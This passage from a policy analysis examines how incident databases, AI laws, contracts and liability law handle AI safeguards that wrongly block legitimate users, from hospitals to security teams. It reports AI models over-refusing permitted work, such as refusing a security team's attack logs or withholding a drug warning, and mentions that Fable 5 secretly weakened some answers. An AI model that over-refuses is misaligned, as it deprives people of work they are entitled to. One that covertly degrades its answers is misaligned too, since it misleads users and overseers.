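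California utilities must report how each fire-prevention shutoff harmed customers. Hashim and colleagues describe no similar duty in any of the three federal proposals, though their comparison is short and could easily have left one out. Without such a duty, a regulator might have detailed evidence about a model's dangers but almost none about how losing access affected the hospitals or security teams that relied on it.

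The original FRONTIER Act required some weighing of benefits. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), safeguards had to be strong enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Independent organisations would have used this standard to assess developers.

The benchmark would do little to discourage unnecessary blocking. Suppose, in invented units, that a precise filter leaves a model with benefits of 95 and a catastrophic risk of 20. An imprecise filter leaves the same risk but blocks so many legitimate users that the benefits fall to 60. Both models pass because their benefits exceed their risks. The model with the imprecise filter would fail only if its benefits fell to 20 or below.

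The benchmark also applied to assessments of developers, not to emergency orders. Under a separate power described in Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order has to be issued quickly, so requiring a long study of customers' losses first would be unreasonable, but a report afterwards would not delay it.

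### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to monitor and respond to safety incidents. An interruption that endangers nobody is unlikely to count as a safety incident.

China's 2025 rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents come closer to covering lost service, because they measure interruptions by how long they last and how many people they affect. Like the American telephone rules, they are better suited to a large outage than to the suspension of one firm's account.

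## What incident databases and voluntary frameworks record

Several organisations collect AI incidents without relying on mandatory reporting. They define incidents more broadly than AI laws do, and one database's rules mention an unjustified account suspension as a possible incident. But these databases depend mainly on news stories and other public sources, and few wrongful blocks become public.

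### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a non-profit archive that opened in November 2020. By October 2025 it held more than 1,200 incidents, according to Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly helped to harm, or nearly harm, people, property or the environment. Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's disclosure. A first-hand social media post is acceptable if it is the only direct evidence. An editor then attaches the source to an existing entry or creates a new one. The database encourages people to submit events even if they doubt the events qualify.

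Editors check that a specific event occurred, that an AI system helped cause the harm, that the harm happened or nearly happened, and that the evidence is good enough. They judge causation by asking whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system's actions, outputs or omissions. A withheld drug warning is an omission, so event 4 could qualify.

Editors normally leave out routine downtime, however many people complain about it, and products that simply fail to answer. An outage qualifies only if it has a documented and consequential effect, such as interrupting emergency care or causing a material financial loss. But the harm doesn't have to be catastrophic. Atherton and McGregor's examples of events that may qualify include "an unjustified account suspension".

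The firm in event 3 would therefore have a reasonable case if it could document what it lost in five days and show that an AI system contributed to the suspension. A classifier that mistook the firm's activity for fraud would meet the second condition, but a simple rule against sign-ups from certain countries would not.

The database also accepts near misses, which it calls "near harm", if something independent of the AI system prevented the harm. A dangerous robot counts if a worker switches it off, but usually not if it shuts itself down. If a pharmacist noticed the dangerous drugs in event 4 before the patient took them, the missing warning could count as near harm. The two hours of refusals might also count if the security team stopped its attackers but could show that the delay had nearly caused damage.

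Tests of filters normally do not qualify as incidents. The independent test that gave exam questions to Fable 5 would be at most an "issue", the database's term for a hazard that has not yet led to a qualifying event.

Once an event qualifies, someone has to classify the harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry. One scheme, CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, has categories such as physical health, financial loss, property damage and violations of civil rights, and lets users add more. A wrongful suspension could go under financial loss, but a search of that category would also return scams.

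Editors also tag each incident with the interests it harmed. Their preferred terms include privacy and information integrity, but none covers availability. So although the database can accept reports of some wrongful blocks, researchers have no easy way to find them.

### What the database records about wrongful blocks

The AI Incident Database covers the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion in *Incident 1604*, found through a web search on 6 December 2026. The entry lists OpenAI as developer and deployer and has 12 source documents attached. Neither the description nor the editor's notes mention that safeguards blocked the investigators, and the list of implicated systems does not include Anthropic's models. However, the first attached document, Hugging Face's own disclosure, describes the refusals.

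The press had covered the refusals. Forlini's headline in Fortune on 20 July was about the American guardrails, and SecurityBrief UK discussed them in a section of its article. The entry probably omits the refusals because editors attach all sources about the same event to one record. Editors may create a second, linked entry when part of an event has its own mechanism and consequences. The refusals involved another company's models, but Hugging Face has not attributed any damage to them, so an editor could reasonably decline to create one. A single search could also miss a separate entry with different wording.

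The database's cases include mistaken content removal. In one of Hoffmann's examples, trolls on TikTok reported posts by creators from minority groups so that the platform's moderation software would remove the posts. Penalties grow with the number of reports, even if an appeal finds that a video broke no rules. Hoffmann classifies this as misuse because the trolls intended harm, so anyone using her categories to count moderation errors would have to look under misuse as well as AI failures.

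Account bans can qualify as incidents under the database's rules, but editors could not create an entry for every mistaken ban. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, about 35 times the number of incidents added to the database in its first five years. Editors could instead treat an episode such as OpenAI's wrongful suspensions on 5 June as one incident, if somebody documented the harm and showed that AI had helped cause it.

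Hoffmann also describes false positives through which people lost something other than access to an AI service. A testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sat an English exam for somebody else. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas as a result.

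In the United States, the software NarxCare scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Doctors who fear losing their licences rely heavily on the scores, and some patients with a legitimate need struggle to get their medicine. These doctors are in a similar position to an AI provider that expects more blame for helping an attacker than for refusing a researcher. The harm to patients is easier to recognise than the harm to a refused researcher, because most people understand what it means to go without a medicine they need.

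### The OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC Repository

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to at least one of these harms:

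- Injury or harm to people's health.
- Disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights.
- Harm to property, communities or the environment.

An event that could plausibly lead to such a harm is a hazard. The EU's AI Act lists similar harms but, unlike the OECD, requires a disruption to be irreversible. The OECD definition would cover a failure like Optus's 14-hour loss of emergency calls if an AI system caused it. A week without a chatbot would count only if it led to one of the listed harms.

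Software selects the entries. Event Registry, a news service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. An OpenAI model discards stories that seem unrelated to AI incidents, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Of about 1,000 AI events a day, the models classify roughly 10 to 30 as incidents or hazards.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July but did not name Anthropic's models until 27 July, after that period had ended. The OECD acknowledges that its software is likely to misclassify later articles as separate events. The monitor's dates can also be unreliable. Its entry on the attack, the OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that dates the break-in to 22 July, nine days after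 it ended.

The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, based on its Common Reporting Framework, a set of 29 criteria from 2025 that uses the same definition of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues describe questions about whether the AI system was the direct cause or a contributing factor, whether several systems interacted, and which groups suffered, such as children or businesses. These questions would suit a wrongful block, which involves both a filter and a model and may be only one of several causes. But the person reporting the block would still need to connect it to a listed harm.

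The AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, also accepts public submissions. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it defines an incident as a sudden event that has become public, has harmed or could harm someone, and amounts to a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". The words "disruption" and "loss" bring this definition closer to covering an outage than the other two. But a wrongful block that stays private can't qualify, and a slow loss of quality might not either, because it isn't sudden.

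| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Six-hour chatbot outage | No, because nobody documented a serious effect | No, because no listed harm followed | Possibly, if it could have caused harm |
| 2. Filter blocks a security team's logs | Possibly, if the delay caused or nearly caused damage | A hazard if the delay could plausibly have led to a listed harm, an incident if it did | Possibly, if it becomes public |
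| 3. Firm loses its account for five days | Probably, if AI helped cause the suspension and the firm documents its loss | Uncertain; lost business may not count as harm to property | Possibly, if it becomes public |
| 4. Filter withholds a hospital's drug warning | Yes, if a public source documents it | Yes, if the press covers it | Yes, if it becomes public |

### Why news-based collection misses wrongful blocks

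A security team usually can't publish the attack logs that a filter blocked, and a hospital has to protect its patients' privacy. Most other users have little to publish, because a block lasts seconds and someone who gets an answer after rewording the question has little reason to call a journalist.

Wrongful blocks are also scattered, so a filter that makes 10,000 mistakes a day may affect thousands of people in different places, none of whom has a newsworthy story. The AI Incident Database normally excludes general statistics that nobody can trace to particular events, so even a good estimate of the total number of wrongful blocks might not qualify for inclusion. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database probably under-represents harms inside private organisations and harms that look like ordinary administration.

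In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) also criticize news-based databases for over-representing dramatic events reported in English. They warn against treating missing data as a sign that no harm occurred. Counts can also exaggerate a problem, because they rise when more people use AI or journalists pay more attention.

Their remedy starts with a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count and over what period. For wrongful blocking, an analyst could ask how many of the security teams that send attack logs to a hosted AI model have a legitimate request blocked each year. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately. If the number of blocked teams rises from 100 to 200 while the number using such models rises from 1,000 to 4,000, the share blocked falls from 10% to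 5% even though the count doubles.

Mengesha and colleagues rank direct measurement from an authoritative source as the best evidence for an estimate, followed by a combination of partial sources and then expert judgment. If the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to estimate. Anthropic's count of reversed bans would be a useful partial source for wrongful suspensions. Outsiders have so little data on blocked security teams that declining might be the only honest answer.

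A single database entry can still represent many people. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 entries for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of those entries each described many cases, and one of them drew on user numbers that OpenAI had released. If a provider published a credible count of wrongful blocks and the harm they caused, editors could likewise record thousands of them in one entry.

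### Voluntary frameworks and lists of harms

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. A company could use it to treat wrongful blocking as a risk and measure it, but is not obliged to. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) criticises both this framework and the EU's AI Act for lacking the detailed procedures that organisations need to apply them consistently.

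In 2024 Agarwal and Nene proposed a standard format and classification for databases of AI incidents in critical digital infrastructure. Agarwal works at India's Department of Telecommunications and Nene at an Indian defence institute. Their later framework has five layers: laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. They find that most countries lack legal mandates, standard classifications and systematic procedures for reporting AI incidents.

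Researchers can measure wrongful blocking with tools such as sets of harmless test questions, but no AI law described here requires providers to use them. There also seems to be no standard definition of a false positive that would let a regulator compare two companies' filters.

Lists of harms for software designers don't cover wrongful refusals well either. The closest of the six categories in Microsoft's *Types of AI harm* is incomplete output, which includes leaving a task unfinished or failing to follow a request. A wrongful refusal arguably does both, but Microsoft's advice is mainly about partial answers that users mistake for complete ones. Its sample feedback form lets users report unsafe content but has no option for reporting that the system refused a harmless request. A company that copied the form would hear about filters that were too weak more easily than about ones that were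 too strict.

Neither Microsoft's six categories nor the CSET categories described above include denial of service or lost opportunity. A hospital could still report an injury caused by a refusal as harm to health, but a researcher who lost a week's work to one would find it much harder to choose a category.

### What researchers propose

Recent research mostly favours wider reporting than the AI laws require, but none of the proposals below appears to include a separate category for withheld service.

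In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. They want AI reporting to include near misses because these are far more common than serious harm. In a hospital study they cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Wrongful blocks may follow a similar pattern, with many trivial cases and a few serious ones.

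However, Wei and Heim warn that product complaints can overwhelm a reporting system. A refused homework question is a product complaint, but it may look the same as a refusal to help a defender during a cyberattack if the form doesn't record what the user was doing. They add that some AI developers give users no way to report harm, and that existing forms don't always record what the harm was.

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, a successful example of voluntary reporting, has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it and cannot punish airlines. People who report get anonymity and some protection from penalties. A similar system for railways attracted only 23 of 800 companies.

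Blocked AI users would need less protection than pilots, since they have no mistake to admit. But the provider holds the records needed to check their complaints, and it might have as little interest in taking part as most of the railways did.

Companies can also exploit vague rules by describing a problem as something the rules don't cover. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that told US investigators their vehicles' faults were not safety-related. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same faults. An AI provider could likewise call a wrongful block a product limitation unless the rules clearly covered wrongful blocks.

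*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes starting with mandatory reports of a few narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports of lesser harms. Most wrongful blocks would fall under voluntary reporting, if anywhere. The proposal would also send reports of AI failures through existing systems where possible, so a fault in a medical device would be reported to the US Food and Drug Administration. This would suit event 4, because the hospital's staff could report the missing warning even if the manufacturer had not noticed it.

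Gailmard and colleagues worry that badly designed regulation could deprive people of the benefits of AI. They want data on real harms so that regulators can avoid restricting useful applications by accident. The same data could also show that a provider's filter was stricter than the danger justified.

Sidhu and colleagues treat filters mainly as tools for detecting incidents, and false alarms as a burden on the staff who review them. A false alarm can also block a legitimate user, which the provider's automated monitoring may not detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also leave open whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, so a month of wrongful blocks could count as one incident or 300,000.

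Hoffmann comes closer to the problem when she describes a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping a model useful. A safeguard that stops a model from writing phishing emails will probably stop it from writing some ordinary emails too. She treats this as a limit on what safeguards can achieve and does not list it as a separate way AI causes harm. Her general advice on AI failures would still help blocked users, since she wants deployers to offer a complaints procedure with human review.

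Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, mention excessive refusals as a possible side effect of training a model to be harmless, and unavailable tools as a possible cause of an agent's failure. With this approach, an investigator of event 2 could treat the refusals as one link between the attack and any damage it caused. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs and give them to investigators on request. Without the provider's logs, the security team could prove that the model refused to help, but probably not why.

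## Who pays when a safeguard wrongly blocks someone

A user who lost service needs a legal claim to recover money, usually against the provider, because an entry in an incident database does not compensate them. The patient in event 4 has a realistic claim because liability law in Europe and the United States covers physical injuries. The firm in event 3 lost only money and will probably bear most of that loss itself.

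### What the contracts promise

Outside Europe, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) offer individuals the service "as is" and do not promise that it will be uninterrupted. OpenAI can suspend an account if it determines that the user broke its rules, that the law requires a suspension, or that the user's activity could cause risk or harm. Because the test is what OpenAI determined, a mistaken suspension may comply with the contract. Suspended users can appeal to the support team, but the terms set no deadline for an answer.

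OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* are more generous to consumers, but much less so to people who use the same service for business.

| | Outside Europe | European consumers | European business use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for suspending an account | OpenAI "determines" that a ground exists | OpenAI must act "reasonably and objectively" | Same as for consumers |
| Lost profits | Excluded | Not specifically excluded; OpenAI accepts some responsibility for foreseeable losses and for its own breaches | Excluded |
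| Most that OpenAI will pay | The past 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | No stated cap | The past 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Where disputes go | Mostly private arbitration | The user's local courts | Courts in San Francisco |

Suppose the firm in event 3 is outside Europe, pays $200 a month for an individual plan and loses $10,000 in sales during its five days without an account. If it had subscribed for a year, the cap on OpenAI's liability would be $2,400. But the firm could not claim even that much for its lost sales, because OpenAI separately excludes lost profits. The subscription fee for those five days is about $33, which OpenAI would not refund unless the law required it.

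Companies that build software on a model usually have a separate business contract, such as Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for customers who use its API. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a version dated June 2025 in which Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a "Service Suspension", including lost data and profits. A customer could argue that a mistaken ban is not a suspension the contract allows, but would have to win that argument before claiming anything.

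In a 2025 copy of its services agreement, OpenAI lets business customers end the contract if an update materially reduces what the service can do. They have five business days after OpenAI's notice to decide, and must then give 30 days' notice. A much stricter filter might count as such an update, but a customer that left would still have to pay to rebuild its software around another model.

Some large customers also have an uptime guarantee. If availability falls below a promised level, such as 99.9%, the provider gives them service credits toward a later bill. These guarantees usually count server errors, so they would not cover Claude's filtered requests, which return the ordinary success code. To get credits for wrongful blocks, a customer would have to negotiate a different formula and agree with the provider on who decides which blocks were wrongful.

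Providers sometimes offer refunds anyway. After Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026, Anthropic reportedly offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026, citing Forbes). The reported offer excluded earlier subscribers, who had also lost the model.

An appeal can restore an account even if the user has no right to money. According to Anthropic's transparency page, as cited in *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded, compared with more than 10% in the first half of 2026. In both periods, there were about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising them.

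### European consumer law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, gives consumers rights that standard terms alone cannot remove. A digital service must have the qualities, including continuity, that are normal for its type and that consumers can reasonably expect. A subscription service must meet this standard throughout the contract. Under the directive's preamble, even short interruptions are a breach if they are "more than negligible or recur".

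This wording applies whatever the cause of the interruption. Five days without an account is clearly more than negligible, so a wrongly suspended consumer should have a good case. A single refusal from a working chatbot is harder to classify. The provider could reply that chatbots normally refuse some requests, and that defence gets stronger if over-blocking is common across the industry. Advertising the service for the task it refused would weaken the defence, because public statements affect what consumers can expect.

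A provider can offer less than the normal standard only if it tells the consumer exactly which characteristic falls short and the consumer separately accepts the shortfall, for example by ticking a box. A general warning in the terms that the service may refuse requests would probably not be enough.

Once the consumer shows that something is wrong, the provider must prove that the service met the standard during the disputed period. This helps users, because only the provider knows why its filter blocked them.

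The provider must first fix the problem for free and within a reasonable time. If it does not, a paying consumer can get a price reduction, even for a minor problem. They can end the contract instead, unless the provider proves that the problem is minor. The reduction would usually be small. It would be about €3.33 for losing five days of a €20 monthly subscription, and less for losing only one subject for those days. A consumer who ends the contract can also retrieve most of the content they created, which may matter far more than the refund to someone with documents in a suspended account.

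The directive also covers changes during a subscription. A provider that tightens its filter needs a valid reason stated in the contract, and the consumer can leave without charge if the change makes the service more than slightly worse. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a new classifier that it expected to flag harmless coding requests more often. This change could have given some subscribers the right to leave without charge.

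Compensation for other losses depends on national law. According to the preamble, every member state already gives consumers a right to damages, but the conditions vary.

The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, which is the largest gap. It excludes the firm in event 3, the security team in event 2 and a biologist who uses Claude at work, although member states may extend the protection to small businesses. Professional users like these often lose more from a wrongful block than consumers do.

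### Product liability in Europe

The EU has also rewritten its rules on defective products. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write them into national law by that date, but the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported that many were behind schedule in June. Models already on sale, such as Fable 5.1, stay under the old 1985 directive unless an update substantially modifies them.

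Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people for the damage its defective product causes, even if it was not careless. Software counts as a product, including AI systems that customers use online, and an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. The directive covers only these kinds of damage:

- Death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm.
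- Damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for professional purposes.
- Destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

Pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or damage to property or data, does not by itself trigger liability under the directive. Wages that an injured person loses while in hospital do count, because they result from the injury.

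The firm in event 3 has no claim, because only natural persons can recover and its loss is purely economic. A self-employed translator is a natural person but would also have no claim, because lost income alone is not enough. Even permanent deletion of the firm's files would not give it a claim, because they are professional data.

The patient in event 4 has a much better case. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and the directive separates safety from fitness for use. A chatbot that refuses a homework question is less useful but not unsafe. But if a product is one "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", such as the smoke alarm mentioned in the preamble, a court must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. A system that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations has the same kind of purpose.

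A missed warning does not automatically prove a defect, because the court has to consider all the circumstances. No smoke alarm, for example, detects every fire. The manufacturer's description of the system would matter, as would any instructions about failed checks. But a manufacturer cannot escape liability just by listing everything that might go wrong.

The patient could sue the firm that sells the medical system. They could also sue the provider of the model inside it, if a defect in the model made the whole system defective. The provider's best defence is that it never sold a warning device. It could argue that the public expects a general-purpose model to refuse some requests, and that anyone who builds a medical system on one should plan for them. Anthropic's warning to developers that refusals arrive with a success code would support that defence.

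The directive also gives the patient an argument against the firm that sells the medical system. A product that relies on an internet connection may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails. A medical system that relies on somebody else's model should probably meet the same standard when the model refuses. It could do so by showing the doctor a message that it was unable to check the drugs. If it displayed nothing, the doctor might reasonably have assumed that the combination was safe.

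Other defences look weak. A manufacturer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but providers know that their filters make mistakes. It may also escape liability if complying with the law caused the defect. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks but does not require them to block warnings about medicines.

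The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the filter's logs. If a company refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the patient only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. These rules don't help a patient who never learns that the system withheld a warning.

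### Negligence and Section 230 in the United States

American negligence law treats financial losses in a similar way. Under the economic-loss rule, someone who has lost only money usually cannot recover it from a careless company unless they had a special relationship with the company or another exception applies. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses near Aliso Canyon, where a gas leak had driven thousands of residents from their homes. The businesses had lost customers but suffered no injury or property damage, so they could not recover their lost income in negligence.

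The court was concerned that once it started compensating purely financial losses, it would have no clear place to stop. A faulty AI filter could raise the same problem because it might disrupt thousands of companies and all their customers. Courts also expect companies with a contract to settle such risks in it. The firm in event 3 is therefore left with its contract terms, which exclude its lost profits.

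The economic-loss rule would not bar a claim by the patient in event 4, because the patient was physically injured. The patient would still have to show that the provider owed them a duty of care and that its mistake caused the injury. The provider would point out that a doctor chose the drugs.

The provider might also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Its best-known part, Section 230(c)(1), stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people write. It probably does not protect a company from claims about text its own model writes. Section 230(c)(2), which covers blocking, protects services that act voluntarily and in good faith to restrict access to material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".

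No court appears to have decided whether the blocking provision covers an AI model's refusal. A provider could argue that it does, because a filter that stops instructions for making poison restricts access to material the provider considers objectionable, and Congress wanted services to filter without fear of lawsuits. Unlike Section 230(c)(1), the provision is not expressly limited to material from other people.

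The provision may not protect refusals, because the answer does not exist until the model writes it, so there may be no "material" to restrict access to. This argument is stronger when a filter stops a request at the start than when it cuts off an answer halfway. Courts might also limit what counts as objectionable. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the provision did not protect a security company that allegedly blocked a rival's software for anticompetitive reasons. A customer could make a similar argument about a filter that blocks work on competing AI models. Fable 5 at first secretly weakened some answers, which would also raise doubts about good faith.

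If Section 230(c)(2) does cover refusals, it could defeat even the patient's claim, because the filter withheld what looked like advice on poisoning. US telephone companies get similar protection when they block suspected robocalls, but in return they must offer callers a free way to complain, which Section 230(c)(2) does not require.

### Whether the Digital Services Act gives chatbot users an appeal

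The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people some rights when an online service restricts their content or account. A company's duties depend on what kind of service it runs.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Explain restrictions in the terms and apply them objectively and proportionately | All services the Act covers |
| Give a user reasons for restricting their content or account | Hosting services, which store information for users |
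| Review complaints free of charge, without leaving the decision to software alone | Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public |
| Cooperate with an independent dispute body, whose decision is not binding | Online platforms |

If a chatbot counted as an online platform, the platform duties would require its provider to give a wrongly suspended user much of what the contracts lack. Small companies are exempt from these duties.

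ChatGPT is now designated as a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. The European Commission announced the designation on 31 August 2026 in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports an average of 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to the end of September. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued in February that a service can be a search engine even if it writes an answer instead of returning a list of links.

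Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) brings risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers. None of these gives an individual user a right to appeal. The designation rests on the search feature, and Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

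ChatGPT may still be a hosting service, because it stores conversations and files for its users. In that case, if OpenAI suspended the account of the firm in event 3 over something the firm had written or uploaded, it would have to give the firm its reasons. Refusing to answer one question is less clearly a restriction that requires reasons. Ordinary chats are private, so they do not make ChatGPT an online platform. Features that let users publish conversations bring it closer to being one, and a user banned over something they published might have a right to complain and go to a dispute body.

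The DSA also lets users, including businesses, claim compensation for losses that a company causes by breaching its duties. But a business banned without a stated reason would have to separate the loss caused by the lack of an explanation from the usually much larger loss caused by the ban itself.

OpenAI lets Europeans appeal suspensions, whether or not the DSA requires it. Its European terms also direct consumers to the Commission's Online Dispute Resolution platform, which closed in July 2025.

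The designation could help blocked users indirectly. OpenAI must assess the risks its service poses to fundamental rights, including the freedom to receive information. Approved researchers will be able to request data to study these risks. They could ask how often ChatGPT refuses legitimate questions about health or politics. OpenAI might object that the refusals come from the chat function rather than search.

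### Whether liability makes providers too cautious

Several lawsuits have been filed over what chatbots wrote. A mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 over her teenage son's suicide, and the parents of another teenager sued OpenAI in 2025. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November. No comparable suit over a wrongful refusal appears to have won damages. Critics of strict filters argue that providers therefore have a financial reason to block too much.

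The argument can be made precise. Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful. If the provider answers a harmful request, the misuse costs society *H*, and the provider pays *L* in damages and lost reputation. If it blocks a legitimate request, the user loses *V*, and the provider loses *v* in business. A provider that considered only its own costs would block when

p × L > (1 − p) × v

Blocking is worthwhile for society as a whole when

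p × H > (1 − p) × V

Suppose, with invented figures, that a blocked user loses $50 and the provider loses 50 cents. Misuse causes $1 million of harm, and the provider pays half. The provider would block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, but blocking would benefit society only if the chance were above about one in 20,000. The provider would wrongly block every request whose chance of harm fell between those two levels.

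In this example, the provider bears 1% of the loss from a wrongful block and 50% of the harm from misuse. If it expected to pay for less than 1% of the harm from misuse, it would block too little. That could happen if victims could not trace an attack to a particular model, or if the harm was greater than the provider could pay. The argument is therefore strongest for lawsuits over injuries to one person and weaker for biological weapons, which Anthropic gave as the reason for its broadest filter.

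Copyright law offers some evidence about how companies respond to uneven liability. A 1998 US law lets a website avoid liability for its users' copyright infringement by promptly removing material when a copyright owner complains. If the website removes lawful material in good faith, the law also protects it from liability to the user, as long as it tells the user and normally restores the material within 14 business days of a valid objection.

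Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied this system in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). About 30% of the removal requests they examined were questionable, and about 4% plainly targeted the wrong material. Some companies said they removed material despite doubts because they feared liability. But the percentages don't measure how often companies obeyed bad requests. An AI provider also has more reason than a website to resist over-blocking, because it sells its answers, while a website may earn almost nothing from any one post.

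Customers do put pressure on AI providers to reduce refusals. Hugging Face and Andrew Ng both turned to open-weight models after refusals, and Anthropic narrowed its biology filter within two months of launching Fable 5. OpenAI advertises fewer unnecessary refusals in its newer models. If refusals cost these companies nothing, they would have little reason to spend money reducing them. In the formula, competition raises *v*.

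This pressure is uneven. Programmers can compare models in an afternoon, and they spend enough that providers want to keep them. A small group with unusual needs has less influence, and a company that has built its software around one model cannot leave quickly. The patient in event 4 neither chose the model nor pays for it, so they cannot pressure its provider by leaving.

Making providers pay for every wrongful block would also raise *v*, but it could lead them to weaken filters that prevent serious harm. Fixed payments like those British electricity companies make after long power cuts would be cheaper to administer than lawsuits, at least for mistakes the provider has already confirmed. For example, a provider that reverses an account ban on appeal could refund the fees for the days lost without making a new judgment about the user.

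## Should wrongful blocking be reportable, and how could a rule work?

None of the AI laws described above requires providers to count the legitimate users their safeguards block. Critics of slow drug approval objected to a similar gap in the 1970s. They argued that when a regulator delays a good drug, nobody can name the patients it harms, so that harm is harder to see than the injuries from approving a dangerous drug.

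### The case from drug approval

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Testing became slower and more expensive. Seidman's 1977 case study, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports the economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 findings on how the law affected consumers. He estimated that it saved them about $100 million a year that they would have spent on ineffective drugs. But it cost them $300–400 million a year through fewer new drugs and less information, and about $50 million through weaker competition, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

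Peltzman compared demand for new drugs at launch with demand four years later. If false claims had misled doctors, demand should have dropped as they learned the truth. Demand barely changed, even for drugs launched before 1962, so he concluded that ineffective drugs had wasted little money.

Economists including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, disputed Peltzman's method. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, agreed with Peltzman that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was too strict, but reported two serious problems with his study. The decline in new drugs began some months before the law took effect, and a similar decline occurred in other countries. Sales are also a poor guide to health benefits, since worthless patent medicines once sold extremely well. Peltzman's dollar figures are therefore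 weak evidence.

The pharmacologist William Wardell had better evidence. He compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971, examined their effects, and concluded that American caution had done patients more harm than good.

The two studies had different receptions. At Senate hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one important drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman declined because he was not a pharmacologist, and Nelson called his study "totally useless". The FDA testified that American patients were missing nothing of value. A year later, with Wardell beside him, another FDA official withdrew that claim. Seidman cannot show that Wardell persuaded the agency, but a list of particular drugs was harder to dismiss than an estimate of the total loss.

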